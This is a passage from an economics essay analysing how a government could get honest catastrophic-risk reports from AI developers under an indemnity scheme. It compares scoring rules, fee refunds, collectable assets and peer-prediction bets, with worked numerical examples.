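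The sums depend heavily on how close the developer's belief is to the threshold:

| True estimate | Quadratic scale | Logarithmic scale | V-shaped stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01% | $200,000 trillion | $4,000 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 1.1% | $2,000 trillion | $41 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 1.5% | $80 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2% | $20 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

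If reports are limited to between 0.01% and 2%, as before, the scales in the 1.1% row correspond to stakes of about $80 trillion for the quadratic rule and $217 trillion for the logarithmic rule. The V-shaped rule still requires stakes that are only a small fraction of either amount.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works out the general version of this problem. Boutilier imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and who asks for a forecast from someone with a relative in the banquet business. An ordinary scoring rule can't stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain when her true estimate is near the mayor's cut-off. Boutilier's main remedy is a "compensation rule" that cancels the expert's interest in the decision. He also considers the case where the decision-maker knows that interest only to within a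 margin δ.

His answer is a limit on the size of the lie. If the rule is smooth, with curvature of at least m, the best lie is no larger than √(2δ/m). If the rule has a kink of sharpness m, as a V-shaped rule does at its cut-off, the limit is δ/m. Both limits use 2δ instead of δ if the decision-maker's errors about different decisions can go in opposite directions. An ordinary scoring rule is a special case, in which the regulator knows only that avoiding the restriction is worth between nothing and $2 billion. The curvature of the quadratic rule is 2b, so the limit for a smooth rule becomes √($2 billion/b), which is a tenth of a percentage point when b is $2,000 trillion. To halve the largest possible lie, the regulator would have to make a smooth rule four times as large, but a kinked rule only twice as large.

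In its general form, the kinked limit assumes a kink at every probability. Each kink uses up some of the stake, so the full version would need an infinite stake. Boutilier later shows that the rule needs to be sharp only near the points where the decision changes, which is much more practical.

He also argues that the remaining lies do little damage. Developers will misreport only when their estimates are close to the cut-off, and a regulator that has put the cut-off in the right place hardly minds which way those cases go. That is reassuring if the regulator really is indifferent at 1%, but legislators may have picked 1% because it was a round number or a compromise. With a $1 trillion loss, each extra 0.1 percentage points of risk adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, so a regulator that would rather have drawn the line at 0.8% will care quite a lot about misreporting when a model's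 risk is 1.09%.

Boutilier suggests weakening the incentive by hiding the cut-off or making the decision partly random. Suppose the developer thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%. Understating its risk by a tenth of a percentage point then raises its chance of getting the $2 billion by only one in ten. This works like an extra fee with a fifth of the slope of L, so the regulator would have to raise the scale of the accuracy reward by only a fifth to keep the understatement the same. But if the decision is partly random, the regulator will sometimes release a model it should have held back. A published schedule of gradually tighter restrictions would spread out the incentive in the same way, without secrecy or randomness.

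### Developers that dislike risk

So far we have assumed that the developer cares only about its average gain or loss. This is nearly true of companies with well-diversified shareholders when the sums are modest, but it might not be true of a company facing a bill for trillions of dollars.

Liu and Saona illustrate the difficulty with the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid by a quadratic rule with a scale of $100. If she reports 75%, she gets $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of $81.25. If she reports 50%, she gets $75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain $75 and reports 50%.

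*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) proves that under all the common scoring rules, risk-averse people overstate probabilities below one half and understate those above it. For a rare event, risk aversion therefore pushes a developer's report up while the fee pushes it down, and the two effects might roughly cancel.

They would cancel only by luck. Liu and Saona describe risk aversion with a standard formula, exponential utility, in which the forecaster's caution and the range of payments matter only through their product. Their forecaster pays no fee, but the fee is easy to add. Suppose one cautious developer would accept a certain $488 billion in place of a coin toss for $1 trillion, so it is close to risk neutral, and another would accept $380 billion. Both believe the risk is 0.5% and face the logarithmic rule and the usual fee.

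| Developer | Report when b is $1 trillion | Report when b is $9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| Slightly cautious ($488 billion) | 0.43% | 5.5% |
| More cautious ($380 billion) | 4.7% | 37% |

The cautious developers overstate the risk because a high report reduces what they would owe under the score after a catastrophe. With b at $9 trillion, a developer that reported 0.45% would owe $49 trillion, but one that reported 37% would owe about $9 trillion. Exponential utility exaggerates the fear of losses this large, so the 37% is not a forecast of what any company would do. But even the slightly cautious developer, which would give up only $12 billion of a $500 billion average to avoid the coin toss, reports eleven times its true estimate. When the reward is large enough to outweigh the lower fee, the report may depend more on the developer's attitude to risk than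 on the danger of its models.

A larger accuracy reward might not reduce bias in the reports. Armantier and Treich show that larger payments increase the bias if people's relative risk aversion rises as the sums grow, reduce it if relative risk aversion falls, and don't change it if relative risk aversion is constant. In their experiment, in which people estimated the chances of dice rolls, higher payments produced larger biases. The sums were tiny compared with an indemnity fee, so this is only weak evidence about companies.

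If the regulator knew how risk-averse a developer was, it could correct the rule with Liu and Saona's method, which adjusts the dollar payments so that their value to a risk-averse forecaster follows a proper rule. But nobody knows exactly how averse a company is to losing $10 trillion. A rule that keeps forecasters honest however risk-averse they are can reveal only whether they think the event's probability is above or below 50%, and every AI developer would presumably say it is below.

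A better fix is a lottery in which the regulator offers one fixed prize and the score sets the developer's chance of winning it. However cautious the developer is, it will then want the highest possible chance of winning, so the bias towards 50% disappears. But understating the risk would still lower its fee, so the prize would have to be enormous.

### Developers with something to lose in the catastrophe

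A lottery does not help if the catastrophe also changes the developer's finances. This is a central result of *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 paper by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, reprinted as a chapter in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). If the forecaster is risk neutral, scoring rules and lotteries both produce honest reports. If she isn't, lotteries work only when she has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules need that condition too, and even then the reports become fully honest only as the payments shrink towards zero.

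This last condition is a problem for an indemnity scheme, because the government has to make the payments enormous to outweigh the fee but tiny to stop risk aversion from distorting the reports.

An AI developer also has a stake in whether its own model causes a catastrophe. Suppose the disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, even though the indemnity paid the victims. The company and its owners would have less money afterwards, so a cautious developer would put extra weight on payments that arrive after the disaster, which are larger if it reported a high risk. The more cautious developer in the table above would treat a 0.5% risk as if it were about 2.2%, before counting the fee or the risk in the score. Armantier and Treich find the same effect in reverse, both in theory and in their experiment, where people who would receive a bonus if an event occurred reported lower probabilities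 for it.

The opposite bias appears if the developer expects to be judgment-proof after a catastrophe, or expects nobody to be left to settle the account. It then cares only about payments in quiet years, which are always larger when it reports a lower risk. Suppose it believes the risk is 0.5%, and that half of that risk comes from catastrophes that would leave the account unsettled. Its best report would be about 0.25% even without a fee, and scaling up the reward wouldn't raise it.

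## Can the reward simply refund what an honest developer loses?

The scales had to be in the hundreds of trillions because the developer kept whatever it gained from a low report, and the score had to outweigh that gain. Boutilier's compensation rule takes the gain away. The regulator pays the usual score minus whatever the developer gains from the decision its report leads to. If the weather forecaster's relative slips her $500 whenever the mayor moves the ceremony indoors because of her forecast, the mayor docks her pay by $500 each time.

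Written out for a report r, the arithmetic is short:

payment = score(r) − gain(r)

total for the expert = payment + gain(r) = score(r)

The refund cancels the developer's gain from understating risk, leaving only an ordinary proper scoring rule. Honest reporting is then the developer's best choice for any scale of that rule above zero.

### Refunding the fee

An AI developer gains a lower fee by understating its risk. The regulator doesn't know the developer's true estimate, so it can't compare the fee with the honest one, but it can compare the fee with any fixed amount that is the same for every developer. If that amount is $5 billion, a developer whose report produces a smaller fee pays the difference, and one whose report produces a larger fee gets the difference back. The regulator also pays a quadratic score with b set at only $1 billion.

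This is how the rule treats a developer that believes its risk is 0.5%:

| Report | Fee | Adjustment | Fee after adjustment | Average loss on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | +$4 billion | $5 billion | $16,000 |
| 0.3% | $3 billion | +$2 billion | $5 billion | $4,000 |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | none | $5 billion | nothing |
| 1% | $10 billion | −$5 billion | $5 billion | $25,000 |

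The $4 billion saving is gone, and the developer would lose $16,000 by reporting 0.1%. That is trivial for a company with tens of billions in sales and wouldn't pay for much careful research into the risk, but the developer no longer has a reason to lie.

Boutilier also proves the converse, that any payment rule under which an interested expert reports honestly must amount to a proper score minus the expert's gain. A regulator that wants honest reports can therefore choose which proper score to use, but must subtract the expert's gain from it.

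### What the regulator has to know

The regulator sets the fee, so it knows exactly how much a low report saves the developer. It knows much less about what else the developer gains from a low report, such as an earlier release or a higher share price.

In principle, the rule handles a release decision in the same way. If a low report gets a model onto the market, the regulator deducts what the release is worth to the developer. The regulator doesn't have to publish its release policy in advance. As Boutilier points out, it can promise to deduct the value of whatever decision it makes, as long as the expert can check afterwards which decision that was. But someone has to put a dollar value on the decision, and the estimates for a month's delay at Anthropic ranged from $0.7 billion to $6.8 billion.

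A regulator that knows each gain only to within δ can't rule out lying, but Boutilier shows that the expert gains at most 2δ from it on average, or δ if the regulator always errs in the same direction. Using the average of the possible gains doesn't restore honesty, because the expert knows whether that estimate is too high or too low in her own case.

The required scale falls in proportion to δ, so better information about the gain makes the score cheaper. A regulator that knew the value of a release to within $200 million, instead of $2 billion, could keep the lie below a tenth of a percentage point with a scale of $200 trillion instead of $2,000 trillion. Asking the developer what the release is worth wouldn't help, because the developer could reduce the deduction by giving a low answer.

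Boutilier advises decision-makers to ask experts who share their interests, who have little stake in the decision, or whom they can force to answer. Independent researchers may have little stake in the decision, but an AI developer fits only the last description.

Making the scheme compulsory can also lower its cost. A developer that was free to refuse might stay out unless it did at least as well inside as it would under the decision it liked best. For the fee, that means refunding everything above the cheapest fee on offer. If the lowest permitted report is 0.01%, the cheapest fee is $100 million, and a developer that reported 0.5% would pay $5 billion and get $4.9 billion back. Trout's programme would be compulsory, so the government could set the common charge above $100 million.

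### The price of the refund

A safer developer that believes its risk is 0.1% also pays $5 billion after the adjustment and receives about $1 billion from the score in a typical year. On average, the riskier developer pays $4.005 billion and the safer one $4.001 billion, a difference of $4 million instead of the intended $4 billion.

Such a refund defeats the purpose of a risk-based fee. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would cut a developer's risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would prevent $4 billion of expected losses a year, so the developer ought to buy it. If developers reported honestly and paid L × p, this one would save $4 billion a year in fees and would buy the measure. With the refund, it would save only $4 million a year, so it would not.

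Refunding the value of a release has the same effect. If a release is worth $2 billion and the regulator charges that amount to a developer whose report of low risk secured it, the developer gains nothing from having made its model safe enough to sell.

The common charge is also hard to set. At $5 billion, a developer with a 0.1% risk pays five times what its cover is worth, and a start-up can't afford the charge. At $100 million, a developer with a 0.5% risk receives a subsidy of $4.9 billion a year.

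The government would still get honest risk reports, which could be useful for planning. But if it used them to decide whom to inspect or whose model to delay, developers could again gain by understating their risk, and the government would have to compensate honest developers for giving up that gain as well.

Scaling the score up to b = $1 trillion would make the riskier developer pay about $4 billion more than the safer one, as a risk-based fee should. But at that scale the quadratic rule pays every developer nearly $1 trillion in each year without a catastrophe, and pays a developer that reported 0.5% only about $10 billion after one. The $4 billion difference comes entirely from the gap between those two payments.

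### Why the charge can't follow the risk

The connection holds for any scheme whose payments depend only on the developer's report and on whether a catastrophe happens. Add up everything the developer pays, including fees and penalties, and subtract the refunds and score payments. Write

- X(r) for the total it pays if a catastrophe happens,
- Y(r) for the total it pays if none does, and
- D(r) for the gap between them, X(r) − Y(r).

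A developer that believes p and reports r pays, on average,

(1 − p) × Y(r) + p × X(r) = Y(r) + p × D(r)

Its net charge, N(p), is this amount when it reports honestly, so N(p) = Y(p) + p × D(p).

Now take a riskier developer whose true estimate is q. It could copy the safer developer's report, and would then pay Y(p) + q × D(p), which equals N(p) + (q − p) × D(p). If the scheme makes honesty the best policy, the honest report can't cost the riskier developer more than that:

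N(q) − N(p) ≤ (q − p) × D(p)

The safer developer could copy the riskier one's report, and the same step gives a limit from the other side:

N(q) − N(p) ≥ (q − p) × D(q)

So the net charge rises with true risk only as fast as the gap between what the developer pays after a catastrophe and what it pays otherwise. The two limits also imply that D(p) is at least as large as D(q), so under an honest scheme, the developers that report the lowest risks must face the largest extra bills after a catastrophe.

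This restates a standard fact about scoring rules. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function, a curve that never bends downwards, which gives an honest forecaster's expected score at each belief. Boutilier builds his rule on this theorem. For a yes-or-no event, the curve's slope is the difference between the payments for the two outcomes.

In the running example, the two estimates are 0.4 percentage points apart. The net charge can rise by $4 billion between them only if D(0.1%) is at least $1 trillion. The developer must then owe at least the whole covered loss of $1 trillion more after a catastrophe than in a year without one. A scheme that keeps reports honest can therefore charge the full price of the risk only by leaving the developer uninsured. The V-shaped rule did so at a single cut-off, and no combination of fees, refunds and scores can charge the full price and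 still insure the developer.

### How much can the government collect?

A developer can't pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe if it doesn't have that much. If A is the most anyone can collect from it after a catastrophe, and the government pays out nothing in quiet years, the gap between what the developer pays after a catastrophe and what it pays in a quiet year can't exceed A. If A is $100 billion, the riskier developer's net charge can exceed the safer one's by at most 0.4% of that, or $0.4 billion.

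The government could also widen the gap by paying developers in years without a catastrophe. To raise the gap to $1 trillion, it would have to pay each developer $900 billion in every such year. It could recover this money only by charging developers about $900 billion in advance, and a developer that could pay that much wouldn't have an A of $100 billion.

Is $100 billion realistic? Anthropic is probably close to the best case among independent developers, since it has just completed the largest share offering in history. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, counted $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. Anthropic (2026) then reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to other technology companies, before fees. Together, these come to about $250 billion. HeadTopics'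 *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* gives a total of $232 billion.

Other creditors would have claims on the same cash. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If all those suppliers ranked equally with a $1 trillion government claim, the government would get about $122 billion of the $232 billion. This estimate is crude. The government could get more if the suppliers resold much of the computing capacity, which would shrink their claims, or less if the company spent a lot of its cash before anyone collected. Still, $100 billion looks like a reasonable guess at what the government could collect from a very rich developer, and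 most developers have far less.

Market value gives a much larger number. At the end of the first day's trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion according to HeadTopics, or about $1.75 trillion according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The difference seems to come from counting different numbers of shares. Either figure exceeds the covered loss, but a share price reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company that had just caused a catastrophe. The government could not simply bill the shareholders either. Microsoft, which is worth about $3.8 trillion, bought shares in the private sale, but it can lose only what it paid for them.

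But the government could take new shares in the company as payment. If Anthropic kept half of the lower valuation after a catastrophe, A might be as high as $650 billion.

| Most the government can collect (A) | Largest extra charge for a 0.5% risk over a 0.1% risk | Yearly reward needed to reach $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (a small developer) | $4 million | $999 billion |
| $100 billion (running example) | $400 million | $900 billion |
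| $232 billion (Anthropic's cash) | $930 million | $768 billion |
| $650 billion (half of Anthropic's market value) | $2.6 billion | $350 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4 billion | nothing |

The poorest developers' charges can reflect their risk the least. A developer could also lower its own charge by keeping little money in the company that trains its models.

### A scheme that a developer could afford

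An honest scheme can fit within a $100 billion limit. Drop the risk-based fee and charge the developer through the score alone, using a quadratic rule with b at $2.5 trillion and reports of no more than 2%. The developer owes

- b × r² in a quiet year, and
- b × [(1 − r)² − 0.96] after a catastrophe.

The 0.96 is a fixed reduction that keeps the second bill at or below $100 billion.

| Report | Owed in a quiet year | Owed after a catastrophe | Average cost if the true estimate is 0.1% | Average cost if the true estimate is 0.5% |
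|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | $95 billion | **$97.5 million** | $477.5 million |
| 0.5% | $62.5 million | $75 billion | $137.5 million | **$437.5 million** |

Each developer pays least by telling the truth and would lose $40 million by copying the other's report. The riskier developer's net charge is $340 million higher than the other's, which is close to the $400 million ceiling but less than a tenth of the $4 billion that its extra risk costs the public.

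To reach the ceiling exactly, a scheme would have to ignore the report and collect $100 billion from any developer that caused a catastrophe. Ordinary liability already does roughly that. So unless the government pays enormous rewards in years without a catastrophe, a scheme that keeps reports honest by scoring them against the outcome gives a developer no more reason to be careful than liability does. Trout designed his programme because he thought the threat of liability was too weak.

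The threat may be stronger than the cash figures suggest, because a developer's owners have their own money at risk. If a catastrophe wiped out Anthropic's $1.3 trillion market value, cutting the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.1% would be worth $5.2 billion a year to its shareholders even without a scheme. The judgment-proof problem might be modest for a company that large and a loss of $1 trillion, but it would be serious for a $16 trillion loss or for a developer worth $5 billion. An indemnity could make the problem worse, because a company is more likely to survive with some of its value intact if the government has already compensated its victims.

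### When nobody is left to pay

In the case of human extinction, A is zero. The developer pays only if there is no catastrophe, so its average payment is

(1 − p) × Y(r)

Whatever the developer believes, it minimises this by choosing the report with the lowest Y, so two developers with very different estimates will choose the same report. Both can be honest only if Y is the same for every report, which means that every developer pays the same price. If the government charged even a dollar more for reporting a higher risk, every developer would report the lower risk.

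A flat reward for each year of survival would also be compatible with honesty and would give developers a reason to be careful, though they already have a much better reason.

Most developers presumably think that some catastrophes are survivable and some are not. Suppose one developer puts the yearly chance of a survivable catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of extinction at zero. Another puts the chance of extinction at 2% and the chance of a survivable catastrophe at 0.098%. Both think that, if there is no extinction, the chance of a survivable catastrophe is exactly 0.1%. Payments can reach them only if there is no extinction, so the same reports are best for both. Rewards based on the outcome therefore can't be used to distinguish them, even though the second developer's models are far more dangerous.

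This is awkward for Trout, who includes existential risks among the uninsurable risks that his programme is meant to price.

### Paying developers after a disaster

The affordable scheme above never pays a developer after a catastrophe. If the government relaxed that restriction, it could double b to $5 trillion and change the 0.96 to 0.98, which would strengthen the incentive for honesty while still limiting the developer's bill to $100 billion. Reporting 0.1% instead of 0.5% would then cost the developer $80 million, up from $40 million.

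But a developer that reported a high risk would be paid after a catastrophe instead of billed. If it reported 2%, it would owe $2 billion in a year without a catastrophe and collect $98 billion after one. After filing that report, it would gain $100 million in expected income for every extra tenth of a percentage point of actual risk.

The payment could lead a company's executives to take less care, though it's hard to imagine them causing a disaster on purpose to collect it. A precaution that costs $50 million and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points would now cost the developer $150 million, because it would also reduce the expected payment by $100 million. The effect would be strongest for a small company with little market value to lose.

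Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study this problem in general. They look for "principal-aligned" payment rules, which give a forecaster no incentive to act against the interests of whoever asked for the forecast. With a single developer and a yes-or-no catastrophe, this means that no report may pay the developer more after a catastrophe than without one. In the notation used here, the gap D must never be negative.

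With one developer, that condition is fairly cheap. In the example, it halves the honesty incentive available from a $100 billion limit. It becomes expensive when several forecasters can each influence the event, because Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned rule relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

Boutilier's account of their result explains why. An organiser can usually save money by asking forecasters one after another, because each pays off the one before and the organiser pays only the last. If every forecaster could also make the event more likely, each would need a separate reward for not doing so. A scheme with ten developers might therefore cost about ten times as much as one that ignored this danger.

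A report can also change the risk even if the developer does nothing wrong. Suppose a developer honestly reports 2%, and the regulator steps in and makes a catastrophe very unlikely. Under the affordable scheme, the developer would owe $1 billion in a quiet year, compared with $2.5 million if it had reported 0.1%. It would in effect pay for a warning that worked, and a developer that foresaw this would be reluctant to give one.

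*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models predictions that change what happens, and finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their predictions to manipulate the world. It also constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this problem, in a model where the user can audit the expert and penalise a failed audit. The audit matters because it gives the user information beyond the forecast and the event.

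### Evidence other than the report

The limit on the net charge applies only to payments that depend solely on the report and the outcome. Catastrophes are a poor basis for charging developers because they so rarely distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones.

An inspection might separate riskier developers from safer ones much better. Suppose inspectors would raise a warning about 90% of developers with a 0.5% risk and only 10% of those with a 0.1% risk. If a warning cost $5 billion, the riskier developer would pay $4.5 billion on average and the safer one $0.5 billion, a difference of the full $4 billion. No developer would owe more than $5 billion for a warning, and it would pay while still in business, so the scheme would work even for extinction risk.

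The same arithmetic applies to near misses, meaning accidents that could have become catastrophes. If the riskier developer had near misses in half of all years and the safer one in a tenth of them, a charge of $10 billion for each year with a near miss would also produce a $4 billion difference.

Nobody has shown that an inspection of AI models can separate a 0.5% risk from a 0.1% risk that reliably, or measured how often near misses turn into catastrophes. Developers might also train their models to pass the inspection, or hide their near misses, because doing so could save them billions of dollars. Trout recommends basing the fee partly on effective compute, which is harder to disguise. But compute mainly measures the size of a training run, so a fee based on it would have the same weakness as the old nuclear fee.

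With a fee based on outside evidence, the government could still pay developers for honest reports and use each report to improve its estimates of other developers' risk. It could score the reports without waiting for a catastrophe if it could compare them with what other experts said.

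## Does scoring developers against other experts' answers need smaller stakes?

If the regulator scored a developer's report against a panel of experts' answers, it could settle payments every year without waiting for a catastrophe. The stakes can also be much smaller, but only if the experts' answers track what the developer privately knows.

### The smallest stake that can work

The limit on the net charge came from comparing what a developer pays after a catastrophe with what it pays in a quiet year. The same comparison works for anything else the regulator can observe, such as an expert's answer or an inspection result. Call it the signal, s, and write

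- C(p, s) for everything a developer pays, net of refunds and scores, if it reports p and the signal turns out to be s,
- P(s) for the probability that a safer developer, whose true estimate is p, gives to the signal s, and
- Q(s) for the probability that a riskier developer, whose true estimate is q, gives to it.

The safer developer's net charge is N(p) = Σ P(s) × C(p, s), where Σ means adding up over every possible signal. As before, honesty is the riskier developer's best choice only if copying the safer one's report would cost it at least as much:

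N(q) ≤ Σ Q(s) × C(p, s)

Subtracting N(p) from both sides gives

N(q) − N(p) ≤ Σ [Q(s) − P(s)] × C(p, s)

The right-hand side is largest if the scheme charges its maximum for every signal that the riskier developer thinks more likely, and its minimum for all the others. The gap between those two charges is the stake, K. So

N(q) − N(p) ≤ K × v, or K ≥ [N(q) − N(p)] / v

Here v is the total variation distance between P and Q, the sum of Q(s) − P(s) over the signals where Q(s) exceeds P(s). It is the largest gap between the two developers' probabilities for any event the regulator might observe.

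Below are the smallest possible stakes for a $4 billion difference in net charge. All the odds are assumptions, because nobody has measured how well experts' answers track a developer's private beliefs about catastrophic risk.

| Signal | Chance according to the riskier developer | Chance according to the safer developer | Shift (v) | Smallest stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe this year | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.004 | $1 trillion |
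| An expert calls the developer risky (weak link) | 51% | 50% | 0.01 | $400 billion |
| An expert calls the developer risky (moderate link) | 60% | 50% | 0.1 | $40 billion |
| An expert calls the developer risky (strong link) | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | $8 billion |
| A failed inspection | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | $5 billion |

The catastrophe row gives the $1 trillion found earlier, and the inspection row gives the $5 billion charge for a warning.

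A simple bet reaches the limit in the moderate case. A developer that reports a 0.1% risk pays its $1 billion fee and also bets $20 billion, at even odds, that the expert won't call it risky. If it believes the risk is 0.1%, it expects to win half the time, so the bet costs it nothing on average. If it believes the risk is 0.5%, it expects to lose 60% of the time, and the average loss of $4 billion cancels what it saves in fees by reporting 0.1%. The gap between winning and losing is $40 billion.

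Asking more experts helps if they form their opinions independently. If each of 50 experts has either a 60% or a 50% chance of calling the developer risky, the regulator can bet on whether at least 28 of them call it risky. The shift in probability then rises from 0.1 to about 0.52, and the smallest stake falls to about $8 billion. But experts who read the same papers and company announcements will tend to make the same mistakes, so the fiftieth answer adds very little.

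### Bets on other people's answers

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) sets out the economics behind these bets. It considers a seller with one object and bidders who know something about each other that the seller doesn't, and works out exactly when an auction can earn the seller as much, on average, as if he knew what every bidder was willing to pay. Each possible bid comes with a side bet on the other bids, which breaks even on average for an honest bidder and loses money on average for anyone else.

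Their condition, convex independence, is that no bidder's expectations about the others can be an average of what other types of bidder expect. Suppose a developer that believes its risk is 0.3% expects a "risky" answer with a 55% chance, halfway between the 50% and 60% above. Then no bet on a single expert's answer can break even on average for that developer and lose money for both its neighbours. A risk-based fee doesn't need this condition, because only riskier developers want to copy the developer's report. One yes-or-no answer is enough as long as the chance of "risky" rises in step with the risk.

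According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), a designer can typically capture all or nearly all of the profit that people make from their private knowledge when information is correlated "even only to an arbitrarily small degree". But the stake grows as the correlation shrinks, so a shift of 0.0001 would be enough in theory but would require a stake of $40 trillion.

Demougin and Garvie (1991), in *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability*, found that a floor on payments to the agent binds only when the signal responds too weakly to what the agent knows, and that the agent then keeps some profit from its knowledge. In the notation used here, a developer that can pay at most $100 billion, and has no large rewards to win, can face a full $4 billion difference only if v is at least 0.04. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*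 (2018) lists limited liability as one of several reasons for failure, along with risk aversion, budget limits, collusion and competition.

The stake needn't be money. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models the control of AI systems that have information their owners can't see, and points out that future permissions can reward or discipline current behaviour. A regulator could likewise threaten to bar a developer from releasing its next model. But unlike a cash bet, which pays an honest developer when it wins, a ban can only hurt it. In the moderate case, an honest, safe developer would face a restriction costing it $40 billion half the time, for an average loss of $20 billion.

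### Scaling up the score

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, turned the idea into a practical method for product reviews. Each reviewer reports only what she saw. A central office uses her report to calculate how likely another reviewer is to give each possible report, then scores those probabilities with a proper scoring rule once the other report is in. If the others are honest, she does best by being honest too.

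In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A reviewer thinks the next reviewer has a 54% chance of a good experience if her own was bad, and a 71% chance if her own was good. If a reviewer who had a bad experience were paid simply for agreeing with the next reviewer, she would be tempted to claim a good one. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects to score −0.69 for telling the truth and about −0.76 for lying.

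Anyone who gains from a particular answer needs a bigger penalty, and Miller and colleagues show that the office can create one by multiplying every score by the same constant. Suppose the reviewer is a developer that has seen signs of danger and would save $4 billion by hiding them. The honest answer scores about 0.07 points more than the lie, so the constant would have to be about $58 billion, and the payments would range over about $52 billion. A bet designed for this one lie would need a stake of only $23 billion, because the shift is 0.18 (0.71 − 0.54, calculated before rounding).

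*A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2026) extends the method to relationships that last for years. It calls the honest answer's average advantage the "peer-information divergence". With the quadratic score and a yes-or-no answer, the divergence is 2v², where v is the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the scale needed. In the moderate case, deterring a $4 billion lie would take a scale of $200 billion, and payments would range over $80 billion, twice the minimum. The result also assumes "continuation neutrality", roughly that today's report doesn't change the reporter's later prospects. A developer that expects closer supervision after a high report doesn't meet this assumption unless the score is also large enough to make up for that supervision.

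### The cheapest payments

Scoring rules are convenient formulas, but they are rarely the cheapest way to reward honesty. *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) finds the cheapest payments with a linear programme, a standard method for minimising a total subject to constraints. The constraints are that honesty must pay better than each possible lie by at least what the lie would earn elsewhere, and that reporting must be worth the trouble.

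In their example, a customer hires a plumber who is good with 80% probability. Good plumbers do a good job 90% of the time, and bad ones do so 20% of the time. For a $100 job, she could gain $6 by complaining falsely (perhaps through a lower price next time) and $2 by praising bad work. Filling in the form costs her $1. The cheapest scheme compares her review with another customer's and pays $8.60 if both praise the plumber, $10 if both complain, and nothing if they disagree. It costs about $7 per honest review, compared with $17 to $22 for scaled-up scoring rules that achieve the same result.

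These prizes are as small as they can be while still offsetting the gains from lying. A good experience raises the chance that the other customer will praise the plumber from 43% to 86%, a shift of 0.43. The two prizes total $18.60, and 0.43 times $18.60 is $8, the sum of the two gains from lying.

Comparing each review with two others instead of one cuts the cost from $7 to $5.50, but adding a third only cuts it to $5.20. A filter that discards suspicious reviews saves more. Jurca and Faltings made theirs strictest on reports that would be worth the most if they were false. With three filtering reports and at most a 2% chance of dropping any useful review, the cost falls to $2. A regulator could similarly give little weight to a developer's very low risk estimate if no other expert supports it. That would reduce the reward for understating the risk, but it would also discount a few low estimates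 that were correct.

### When the average sets the payment

In the work so far, the gain from a lie is a fixed amount. Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020), in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, studied a case closer to Trout's survey, in which everyone's answers together decide what each respondent gets. Their example is a web service that promises fast responses and refunds its users if it breaks the promise. Each of n users sees whether the service was fast or slow and sends in a one-word report. Every user then receives

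G × (the share of users who reported "slow")

where G is the full refund. Without any further payment, each user does best by reporting "slow" whatever she saw, and the company refunds everybody. Put "safe" in place of "slow" and a lower fee in place of the refund, and the users become AI developers.

Goel and colleagues add a side payment that an earlier paper had designed for a setting without refunds. The organiser picks another user at random, and a report of y earns

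- b × (1/share of y − 1) if the other user also reported y, and
- −b if the other user reported something else.

The "share of y" is how often y appears in everyone else's reports across all similar questions. Matching on a rare answer therefore pays more than matching on a common one. The organiser doesn't need to know what anyone believes.

The scale this needs is easy to derive. A user who saw fast service and reports "slow" raises the share of complaints by 1/n, which is worth G/n to her. By lying, she gives up b × ρ in side payments on average, where

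ρ = P(fast | fast)/P(fast) − P(slow | fast)/P(slow)

P(fast) is the chance she originally gave to another user seeing fast service, and P(fast | fast) is the chance she gives it after seeing fast service herself. The two "slow" terms work in the same way, so ρ measures how strongly her own experience changes what she expects others to report. Honesty pays if b × ρ is more than G/n, which means

b > G/(n × ρ)

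The paper's first theorem has the same condition, where ρ is the smallest value for any respondent. If the organiser overestimates ρ, respondents can gain by lying, but only a little. For example, if the organiser believed ρ was 0.2 when it was 0.1, each respondent could gain at most half of G/n.

For developers, suppose G is the $4 billion fee saving, n is 50, and seeing signs of danger raises a respondent's estimate of the chance that another respondent has seen them from 50% to 55%. Then ρ is 0.2 and the scale must exceed $400 million. At that scale, a match pays $400 million and a mismatch costs $400 million, so the stake is $800 million. The general limit gives the same figure, because the outside gain is $80 million and the estimates of a respondent that has seen danger and one that hasn't differ by 0.1 (55% against 45%).

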